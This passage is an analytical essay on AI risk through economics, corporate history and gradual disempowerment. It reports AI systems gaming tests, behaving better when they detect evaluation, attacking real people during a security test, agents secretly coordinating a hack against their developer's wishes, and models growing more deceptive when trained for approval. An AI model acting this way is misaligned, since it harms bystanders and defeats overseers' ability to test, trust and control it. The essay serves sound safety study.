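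AI designers face much the same limits. They overlook side effects, run out of time, or want something they cannot yet turn into a reward. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the boat learned to circle among the point-scoring targets instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, so they want designers to plan for an incomplete reward.

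People manage with incomplete contracts because much of what they agree to is never written down. Suppose a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention hurricanes or rot, but most people would excuse the farmer if a hurricane destroyed the crop, and would excuse the buyer from paying if the peas arrived rotten. Law and custom supply the missing terms for people, but the boat had only its points to go on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can connect a bare instruction to the surrounding law and culture, as people do.

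Large language models have since been trained on a vast amount of human writing, and one of them would probably guess that nobody wants rotten peas, but it might not act on that guess. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code. After the training, but not before it, the model suggested hiring an assassin to a user who had trouble with their spouse. People also know rules that they do not follow. Law and custom work partly by telling people what others expect and partly by giving them reasons to comply, and a machine could learn what others expect without acquiring the reasons to comply.

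Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a machine's interests can conflict with its designer's, even though the designer gives the machine its goal. The conflict can arise once training begins with the wrong reward. The machine can then score higher on that reward in ways that harm the designer, and the designer can do better by restraining the machine. The two authors call a system in this position weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system would also manipulate people, alter its hardware or rewrite its own reward.

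### Agents more capable than their principals

The systems that worry many alignment researchers are strongly strategic, and economics has less to offer on these. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has described a future in which influence-seeking AI systems game every standard people set, until people suddenly lose control. An automated corporation, for example, might run off with the money. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear does not fit the large, mostly economic literature on agency failures.

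That literature often measures the damage by the agency rent, which is what an agent gains because the principal lacks information. Suppose repairing a roof will cost a builder either £800 or £1,000, and only she knows which. To be sure she accepts the job, the owner must offer £1,000. If the cost is £800, the builder gains £200, and the owner overpays but still gets the roof repaired.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed whether such findings settle the dispute and concluded that they do not transfer easily. Delegation is only part of what happens in the feared scenarios, so the agency rent is too narrow a measure. In one of Christiano's examples, an automated police force begins seizing property, which would do far more damage than overcharging for its services. The models also seldom include an agent more intelligent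 than its principal, and their results may not hold if the assumptions change.

Carlier and Davidson still think that new versions of the models could be useful. AI agents might accumulate wealth and influence through agency rents, and the models are the best available way to estimate the size of those rents. Such estimates would be relevant to a wide range of possible futures, though perhaps not the most extreme.

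Hanson's argument also assumes that someone can hold the agent to account. *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, a reply to him, notes that human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that he assumes institutions or rivals will stop AI systems from doing so. The builder who takes £1,000 and leaves the roof open can expect to be sued. Whether courts could hold a very capable AI to account as effectively is an important question, but we can't answer it with models that take enforcement for granted.

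Some recent work is more confident about the economic approach. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents which secretly pursue their own goals combine hidden information and conflicting aims in a familiar way. It traces new terms such as "covert subversion" to ideas already defined in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people with private information. A shared vocabulary should help researchers avoid repeating old work, but it doesn't settle who would enforce the rules.

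### Prices as a restraint

Each model described so far has a single principal. Pinter models an economy with many firms to see whether competition keeps their AI agents from diverting computing capacity to unauthorised tasks.

An agent might, for example, spend capacity on passing performance tests without producing the software its firm wants. It values both the firm's profit and its score on this unauthorised task. Each additional unit of diverted capacity raises the score by less, so the agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to expected profit as to the score.

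If all the agents divert more capacity away from useful work, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with. They want fewer employees at the old wage, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Because useful AI is scarcer and labour is cheaper, each further unit of useful AI adds more to profit, which gives the agents a reason to return to useful work. With the values in Pinter's main illustration, halving the useful capacity makes the next unit about 74 per cent more valuable.

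Shared risk weakens this restraint. In the model, diversion raises the probability of an event that destroys part of every firm's output. Each agent is too small to affect the probability noticeably, so it ignores the danger it adds for others. But it does respond to the danger from everyone's diversion, because a disaster would wipe out profits and leave its test score untouched. As the risk rises, useful work becomes less rewarding compared with gaming the tests.

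If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle in very different states. Pinter's example, in which a disaster would destroy 99 per cent of output, has equilibria with about 3, 35 and 87 per cent of capacity diverted. The middle one is unstable because small errors in agents' expectations grow. Firms can expect to keep roughly 86 per cent of their profits when 3 per cent of capacity is diverted, but only about 2 per cent when 87 per cent is diverted, which leaves the agents little reason to earn any.

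Pinter chose these numbers to show what is possible. When he asked four language models for plausible values, their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion. This is weak evidence because AI systems' guesses are a poor substitute for measurements of how AI agents behave.

Two assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that a disaster does not reduce the agent's score in the same proportion as profits. If it did, common risk would no longer encourage diversion, although each firm would still endanger the others. The second is that the agent places some value on profit. If it valued only its score, prices would not restrain it.

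Firms can also pay for hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. If they all do, useful production and wages rise, and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Pinter finds that firms do better by shifting a little spending from AI capacity to testing than by simply testing more. His model is valuable here because it combines a proxy that misleads one firm's agent with an externality that affects every firm.

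### Does a market have an objective to correct?

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI Objectives Institute, compared markets with AI more directly. In an online discussion of the institute's work, he suggested thinking of some bad market outcomes as "missing components of the objective function that those markets are systematically optimizing for". On this view, the market's objective omits clean water much as the website's objective omitted diversity.

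Another participant objected that a market is only a group of people who pursue their own interests and trade with one another, with no source code in which anyone could set an objective. On this view, bad outcomes arise because people's choices interact in ways that keep them from reaching a result they would all prefer, not because a designer gave the market the wrong goal.

In his comment, Eckersley had already called for a careful, algorithmic approach to whether and how to add missing incentives. He warned that taxes, regulations and product labels could easily do unintended harm through Goodhart's law, and he also regarded these failures of intervention as deeply analogous to failures of AI safety. This answers the suspicion that he thought markets were easy to reprogram, but it doesn't show that a market has an objective.

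Economic theory gives him some support. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that a market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare if people can trade everything, including effects on third parties, and nobody has market power, private information or trading costs. The weights depend on what people own at the start, so people who own little count for little. One can describe such a market as if it had an objective, though nobody chose it. A polluted river is a case where these conditions fail. The market may then not be maximising anything, not even the old sum with one term missing.

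For a single externality, the distinction makes little practical difference. The parcel vans on the quiet street each saved their company £1 and cost the residents £1.50. A charge of £1.50 per van would send them back to the main road, whether we describe the charge as adding a missing term or as changing one company's incentives.

The distinction matters more when several things are wrong at once. In Pinter's example, AI agents divert about 61 per cent of computing capacity in one industry and 0.25 per cent in another. A small charge on AI capacity in the first industry makes people better off, but the same charge in the second makes them worse off. The second industry then produces less, so the first industry's product becomes less scarce and its agents have less reason to do useful work. Charging both industries still helps, but less than charging the first alone. Someone who considered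 only a missing cost could easily have charged the wrong industry.

The objector therefore describes markets better, though Eckersley is right that outsiders can sometimes improve them. His analogy fits the regulator best, because people do write down a tax or a target, and they can leave things out of it.

### Firms, bureaucracies and markets

The shared theory fits firms best, since managers choose what to measure and employees have limited time. It can also explain some of the cheating, because Holmström and Milgrom allow for measures that employees can raise by doing things the employer doesn't want, such as manipulating accounts. They mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her geography pupils the answers to state tests to improve her rating. An AI agent that passes a software test without solving the problem is doing much the same.

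Holmström and Milgrom's theory explains why bureaucracies have rigid rules better than it explains the harm those rules do. In their model, an employer who cannot measure good work well should rely less on bonuses and more on prohibitions. An office may ban personal telephone calls, for example, because it could not enforce a limit of 2 per cent of the working day. But this makes the rules look like a sensible response to a hard problem. Incomplete contracting explains the harm better, because a rule written for ordinary cases will also be applied to unusual ones, and somebody has to notice when it does not fit. Robodebt removed most of the staff who used to notice. In this respect, an automated bureaucracy has nearly the same defect as a machine with an incomplete reward.

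The theory fits markets least well. It describes the firms within a market and, with additions like Pinter's, some of the ways their agents affect one another. But a market has no principal whose wishes it could fail to follow, and an externality like the noise of the parcel vans can occur even when every agent obeys its principal.

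## Does the record of corporations tell us how dangerous AI will be?

Large companies can do things no individual can, and they often want things the public does not, but humanity has survived them for centuries. Some people take this as a reason to worry less about AI, while others worry more because of the harm companies have done. Principal-agent theory cannot settle the matter, because it explains why delegated work goes wrong but is little help in estimating how badly.

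### A devil in their own image

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI designed to pick strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, compared this AI to a technology company. He argued that start-ups also want to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, so the technologists who feared such an AI had imagined unchecked capitalism and created "a devil in their own image".

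Chiang was struck by how little insight these imaginary machines have. They can solve problems that no human can, but they never consider whether what they are doing is a good idea. He realised that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations resemble superintelligent machines, since both are "non-human optimizers" that push hard towards one goal and ignore most of what people value. But he thought it very strange to conclude from this that fears about AI are absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars for good physical reasons, he argued, but the resemblance does not show that nobody will ever build one. Alexander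 also pointed out that the worry started outside Silicon Valley, with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later.

Several readers commented that Alexander had missed the point because Chiang was writing about capitalism, not forecasting AI. Chiang's emphasis was on capitalism, and his essay ends with a plea for companies to behave better. But he also wrote that fears of superintelligent AI reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon concerned him far more than a superintelligence. The resemblance between corporations and AI does not support these judgments about AI.

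In Chiang's account of corporations, clever people can know that their company is doing harm and carry on because nothing rewards them for stopping. If he is right, intelligence does not guarantee restraint. An AI model provided an example in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

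### An argument that proves too much

The researcher Katja Grace made a more careful argument from corporations. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out what she took to be the standard case that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. It has three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are useful and because training may produce them by accident.
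2. Their goals will probably be disastrous for people. Nobody knows how to specify what humans value or how to give an AI a chosen goal, and most goals give a system some reason to want control of everything.
3. Systems with such goals will take control of the future, either quickly, through far superior intelligence, or slowly, by accumulating money and power.

Grace then replaced "AI" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their goals differ from the public's, and nobody has a reliable way to correct them. They can do far more than an individual, and they accumulate money and power. By this reasoning, corporations should already be leading us towards a future about as bad as an empty universe. Grace admitted that a couple of details, such as those about machine learning, do not carry over, but did not think they were essential. Corporations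 cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity.

If an argument leads to a false conclusion when applied to corporations, it must be missing something when applied to AI. Grace suggested that the argument might fail for corporations because they consist of people, who can rein them in, because they are not smart enough, or because they do not pursue their goals consistently enough. Any of these could be the reason, but anyone arguing for AI risk then has to add it as a premise and show that AI is different. Her argument therefore exposes a gap in the case for AI risk but does not show that AI is safe. Grace thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

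One argument that AI could be more dangerous than corporations is that corporations have no clear route to becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity. The largest private employers have a few million staff in a world of eight billion people. Their staff only partly share the company's aims, and coordinating them is expensive. AI may not have these limits, and people will have reason to keep building more capable systems as long as valuable problems remain unsolved. On this view, an AI slightly more capable than one person might be no more dangerous than a company, and the danger comes from the more capable systems people build later.

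This is a good reply, but it relies on a forecast that AI will outgrow our ability to control it. Our defences will improve as well, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. A soldier today is far deadlier than one with a sword and shield, yet no soldier can seize a country alone, because the other soldiers have modern weapons too. A coup needs accomplices who trust one another, and many fail for lack of them. The danger from AI therefore depends largely on whether AI systems would join forces against people.

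Other critics doubt that corporations are as harmless as Grace's argument requires. In the comments on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reader thought it obvious that some corporations could pose an existential risk if left unchecked, but declined to quantify the risk. The same reader expected AI to be harder to govern, because multinational companies already pay teams of accountants to find gaps in tax law, and a company with advanced AI could apply far more intelligence to finding loopholes.

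Governments may be a better comparison than companies. If the most powerful AI systems pose the greatest danger, we should compare them with the most powerful human organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, and have several times come close to using them. Some have seized enormous power over their own people and killed millions. Governments also restrain companies, and would never allow them to keep nuclear weapons, so we do not know how companies would behave without a stronger organisation to restrain them.

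However, no government has ever ruled everyone, and none has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. This makes the record of governments hard to interpret, but it is clearly less reassuring than that of companies. Our survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to discuss the question if any organisation had destroyed humanity. Near misses are more informative because people survive to record them, and governments have had some very bad ones.

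### Aircraft and Go

Grace's suggestion that corporations are not smart enough is partly right. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because the work divides well among specialists in engines, wings and electronics. The board game Go cannot be divided up this way. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked the strongest Go player on its staff, but it would not have played much better than that person and would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world, whose players voted on their moves over the internet.

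Collecting ideas from more people brings diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100, and about two-thirds of ideas score between 90 and 110. The best of ten ideas will score about 115 on average, the best of 100 about 125 and the best of 1,000 about 132, so the last 900 people add only seven points. Even these gains assume that managers can recognise the best idea. A committee of experts would probably have rejected one of the moves that helped the program AlphaGo win a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator at first took the move for a mistake.

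Teams of AI agents have similar limits. In *Language model teams as distributed systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of a larger team depends on the structure of the task and follows laws that computer scientists already knew from networks of computers. For example, if a tenth of a job must be done one step at a time, a team of equally fast workers can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one worker could, however large the team is.

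AI agents can gain a lot from working together when the task is suitable. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share their findings while they worked on unfamiliar puzzles. A team did as well as four times as many agents working separately, and could reliably solve a puzzle that no single agent solved. Four agents working together also shrank a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best result from four separate agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution. But separate agents could do better when computing power was short or progress was hard to measure. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), doubts that large swarms of agents will bring dramatic increases in ability.

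So an AI team gains from size much as a company does. The more important difference is that developers can also improve each member, which helps even with tasks that can't be divided. Chiang himself mentioned that the program AlphaGo Zero became the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself, which no company could have trained an employee to do.

### Speed, copying and self-improvement

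An insurance company may settle 10,000 claims a day and still take three weeks to settle each one. Companies can do a great deal of work, but they react slowly because they have to wait for people to read, meet and decide. This gives governments, which are also slow, time to respond. AI agents can both do a great deal of work and react quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that current institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

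An AI developer with enough computer chips can also expand its workforce by copying it, while other companies have to find, train and pay new people. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, all running the same model, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Agents can also coordinate when nobody has asked them to. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 700 of them found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the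 attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

Anthropic found that current AI agents still make mistakes when they have to treat one another as independent peers with their own goals, although comparisons between corporations and superintelligence often assume that copies of an AI would cooperate perfectly. Agents can also repeat the failures of human organisations. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same business problems to single agents and to teams whose members had roles such as research director or cost analyst. One problem was how a regional bank could increase its profits. Countrywide Financial, a real lender, had increased its own by discriminating against borrowers.

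The teams' proposals were better for business than those of single agents, but less ethical. People who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' work an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, against 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but most of it remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. When other agents raised concerns by email, their teammates ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. Wells Fargo's regional executives had a similar experience when they objected to the sales plans year after year.

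With a newer Anthropic model, the ethics gap on these business problems fell from 0.48 to 0.05, but the gap did not shrink on another task, building a system to recommend news articles. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. So this failure is not inevitable, but it is some of the best evidence that AI systems and companies can share a cause of harm and not just a resemblance.

AI might differ most from a company in its ability to improve itself. The evidence is also thinnest here, because no AI has yet improved itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. A company can train and reorganise its staff, but it cannot redesign their brains. An AI might improve the algorithms it runs on, then use its new abilities to improve them further. How much this matters depends on how quickly each round of improvement follows the last. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes a year to develop.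 If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into two years, whereas only two will fit if each takes a year. Grace pointed out that technology has long helped to improve technology without causing an explosion, and Naam doubts that self-improvement will cause one in AI soon.

### Human staff and equal rivals

A company's staff have their own reasons to stop it from doing certain things. Tobacco executives sold a product that killed their customers, but they would have refused a plan that killed everyone, because they and their children would have died too. The law can also punish them personally. If a chief executive had a competitor murdered, the company would get most of the benefit and the executive would go to prison.

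Such motives protect outsiders much less when only outsiders are harmed, as happened to Wells Fargo's customers and Robodebt's victims. Relying on human staff may therefore explain why companies have not destroyed humanity even though they often mistreat people. A superintelligent AI would not need to persuade any staff, and people would also lose some of this protection against institutions that no longer needed human workers.

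Rivals, governments, suppliers and journalists can also restrain a company, and they think about as fast as its own people. A two-month lead gives a carmaker little advantage over a competitor. But if AI began to make a decade's progress in two months, the leading system could become too strong for the others to restrain. Nobody has observed this. Several companies had capable models in 2026, which is reassuring, but Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to that of Mythos 5 in models from other developers, and rivals with the same faults may not correct one another.

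AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* suggests that people could protect themselves from AI as they do from companies, by keeping track of which systems are trustworthy and making them compete for users. This could work well against an AI that gives bad advice or overcharges. It would not help if the competing systems secretly cooperated. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can do so against their developer's wishes, at least when they come from the same developer.

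### Tests that nobody could run on a person

In one important respect, AI should be easier to control than a company. A developer can put identical copies of a model in exactly the same situation as many times as it likes, and no copy will remember the earlier tests, whereas an employee would remember the first time. The developer can also directly examine the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

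Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs of the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who ran it once would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who ran it ten times about a 10 per cent chance. But repeated testing can also be dangerous. The institute had connected the model to the internet, and those nine runs affected real people.

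With an AI, investigators can also change one detail, such as the target, and leave everything else alone. Nobody could do this at Wells Fargo, where easier targets and tighter controls came at about the same time. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on two of Anthropic's models in which a single line was added to a task, stating that it was part of a test of how agents behave. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of attempts instead of 34 per cent, while the rate for the older Fable 5.1 only fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

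If the result holds up, it shows how useful such tests are and how they can fail. A model that behaves better when it detects that it is being tested may look safer than it is, and repeating the same test will not correct the mistake.

Looking inside the model may help. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that partly reveal what a model is processing. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the tools suggested that Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. But Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, which would be the most useful thing to know.

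AI systems can also leave much fuller records than employees do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after discovering four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and an AI model reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. Wells Fargo's directors, by contrast, needed years to learn how many people the bank had fired. Still, an earlier search by Anthropic had missed one of the four cases because it left out some transcripts. A developer that holds the weights and the records can also choose what outsiders see, much as the bank did.

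### Illustration, warning and reassurance

Corporations are a good illustration of how a capable system can do serious harm without being malicious or stupid, even when many people inside it know better. Many people assume that a dangerous AI would have to be one or the other. The comparison is less useful for conveying what a superintelligence could do, because someone who pictures a very large company will imagine something that reacts slowly, depends on human staff and loses to computers at Go. Some people also complain that the comparison derails discussions of AI risk.

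The record of corporations shows that an organisation can be competent and have decent members and still be unsafe, so we should not expect AI to be safe merely because it is intelligent or because each agent in a team behaves well alone. The record does not show that AI could cause human extinction, because no company has come close to causing it. For less extreme harms, experiments like those of Shen and colleagues are better evidence than corporate history because they test AI systems directly.

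The record of corporations is weakest as evidence that AI will be safe. Companies have been controllable largely because they are slow, need human staff and face rivals and governments at least as strong as they are. Advanced AI might lack all of these restraints. The conclusion also depends heavily on the comparison chosen. The record of companies is reassuring, but another argument on AI Impacts' list starts from what humans have done to orangutans, which is alarming. That argument has its own problems, since elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously come to dominate them.

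Grace's challenge still has some merit, because anyone who predicts catastrophe should say which of these restraints will fail and why. The history of companies is somewhat reassuring about AI systems that depend on people for electricity, money and permission to operate, but it becomes less reassuring as that dependence declines.

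## What happens to institutions when AI does their work?

A company's human staff can restrain it only while it needs them, and the same is true of a government's taxpayers and a shop's customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove these needs one after another, until people had little influence over the economy, culture or the state. They call this gradual disempowerment and think it could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power.

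### How people could lose their leverage

The argument starts from the premise that today's economies and states serve people fairly well. On this account, they do so partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. A city's bus drivers can vote for a different mayor every few years, but they can also stop the buses tomorrow by going on strike. If the buses drive themselves, the drivers lose that power and have only their votes. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this kind of influence because no society has ever had to do without it.

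In the economy, each step in replacing workers with AI would look sensible. A firm that replaces its accountants with cheaper and better software earns more, and a competitor that keeps its accountants out of loyalty falls behind. Managers later face the same pressure, because a firm that waits for a person to approve every decision is slower than one that doesn't. In rich countries, pay for work makes up roughly half of national income or more. As that pay disappears, most people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what those people want.

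Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers gave their subjects rights partly because they needed money and men for their wars. They also point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and often pay little attention to what their citizens want. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. It might also have automated police that would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

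This is the best historical evidence for the argument, but it is indirect. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it was already one when it found the oil. So good institutions may survive a change in where a government gets its money. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and no country has yet shown what happens when a government needs none of these.

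The claim about culture is more speculative. Ideas spread when people copy one another. Until now, an idea that made its followers stop farming or raising children tended to disappear with them. If machines do the farming and AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could keep spreading no matter how badly its followers fare.

People who lose power in one area would normally use their power in another to win it back. For example, workers who lose their jobs can vote for a government that protects them. Kulveit and colleagues think that losses of power in different areas would reinforce one another and make this harder. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion, and the resulting laws can increase their profits. A government that relies on those companies for revenue has a reason to pass such laws. Eventually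 people might be unable to get even food, and by then they would have no way to reverse the process. Companies already lobby, but nobody has shown that these effects would be strong enough to overcome all resistance.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Scott Alexander described much of the economic part in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines because machines are more profitable. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies, so the economy keeps growing but no longer for anyone's benefit.

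Alexander saw a difficulty with his own story. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones to those companies, so every chain of purchases should end with a human customer. Similarly, every chain of ownership should end with a human shareholder. He thought of two ways this could go wrong by accident. A company that trades steel for mining robots and another that trades mining robots for steel could keep each other in business without any human customer. Or small errors could compound along a chain. If each of 100 companies delivered 98 per cent of what the next one wanted, the final customer would get only about 13 per cent of what they wanted. Alexander did not expect the future to look like this, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive first.

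Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, explained how people might lose control while still nominally having it. Machine learning is better at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, than goals that they can't, such as working out whom the voter should support. Companies would therefore become very good at making profits, eventually by manipulating customers, and police forces would become very good at reducing complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors would still own the companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking that their money was changing the world. People could fix the early problems by choosing better proxies for what they wanted, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. The scenario assumes that researchers fail to make AI systems do what their operators intend, so it is not an argument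 that obedient AI would be dangerous.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch came closer to that claim in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue no matter who carries out its steps. Critch's simplest example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one person away from the restaurant.

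Critch's main example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. In one version they automate their managers first, and in another their engineers, but people lose control either way because competition rewards whoever automates most. The companies sell so many cheap goods that it is hard to show in court that they have harmed consumers. Countries that regulate them strictly fall behind countries that don't. Making one company's AI safe would achieve little, because a competitor could take that company's place. Critch therefore wants both safer AI and ways to reduce the competitive pressure.

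### Training AI to win customers, votes and attention

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Researchers can already test this part of the argument. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and checked whether the models became less honest.

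El and Zou used two small models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians, and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on the versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred. In a second method, which usually worked better, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, the trained model competed with the original on new items, and they used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check both models' texts for deception.

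These are the results for the second method. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Kind of deception | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
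| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The clearest result is for Qwen on social media, where disinformation almost tripled. Some of the falsehoods were small. One source article reported that a bombing in Pakistan had killed at least 78 people, and the post written after training put the number at 80. The models did this even though they had been instructed to be truthful.

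The sales result for Llama is much weaker than it looks. El and Zou report a 14 per cent rise in pitches containing misrepresentation, but this amounts to about three more such pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was exactly the same before and after training. On social media, Llama's posts became more popular after training and contained less disinformation.

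The results also depend on how the simulated people are described to the model that plays them. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with facts such as age and income, the models still learned to win. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent on average. In elections, disinformation did not rise, but populist language rose by 19 per cent. El and Zou also count populist language as a harm, which many politicians would dispute.

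Real people liked the trained model's writing about as much as simulated people did. Participants read pairs of sales pitches and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. The trained Llama won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. But the participants never received the products. One trained model had made up the claim that a watch case was silicone, and a real buyer could have discovered this and avoided the seller in future. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish such fabrication.

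Some companies already restrict this kind of training. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election material, though they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

The experiments are some evidence that competing for people's approval can make an AI more deceptive. If so, voting and consumer choice are less dependable controls than they seem. But the models needed their audience's approval to succeed, so the experiments do not show what happens once institutions no longer need people's approval.

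### Organisations without human staff

A fully automated company would have no employees to object to its plans. Shen and colleagues found that teams of AI agents gave more profitable but less ethical business advice than single agents. They also gave the agents two software tasks, which are useful because the harm is easy to count.

In one task, agents built a system to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home, so a system could save money by missing cases. In the other, agents built a system to recommend news articles, and false stories attracted more views on average. Single agents usually added fixed safeguards to the news system, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost always relied on a language model alone.

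The teams left out the safeguards without being told to. A manager agent divided the work into parts, and any concern it did not write into one of them tended to disappear. Agents also checked one another's work badly. In one case, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced system, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. On the business problems, Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of agents and found that team structure made little difference. Adding more review did not close the gap either.

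The newer Anthropic model that nearly closed the ethics gap on the business problems also cut it from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task, but not on the news task. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and compared AI teams with single agents, not with companies of people. Their results therefore do not show that replacing human staff makes a company worse. Wells Fargo's branches had thousands of human employees, who did not stop the fake accounts.

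### Ownership, votes and loyal advisers

People might keep control even if nobody needed their work. A critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the machines. Human owners would receive all the income unless AI systems earned some for themselves, and governments could tax that share.

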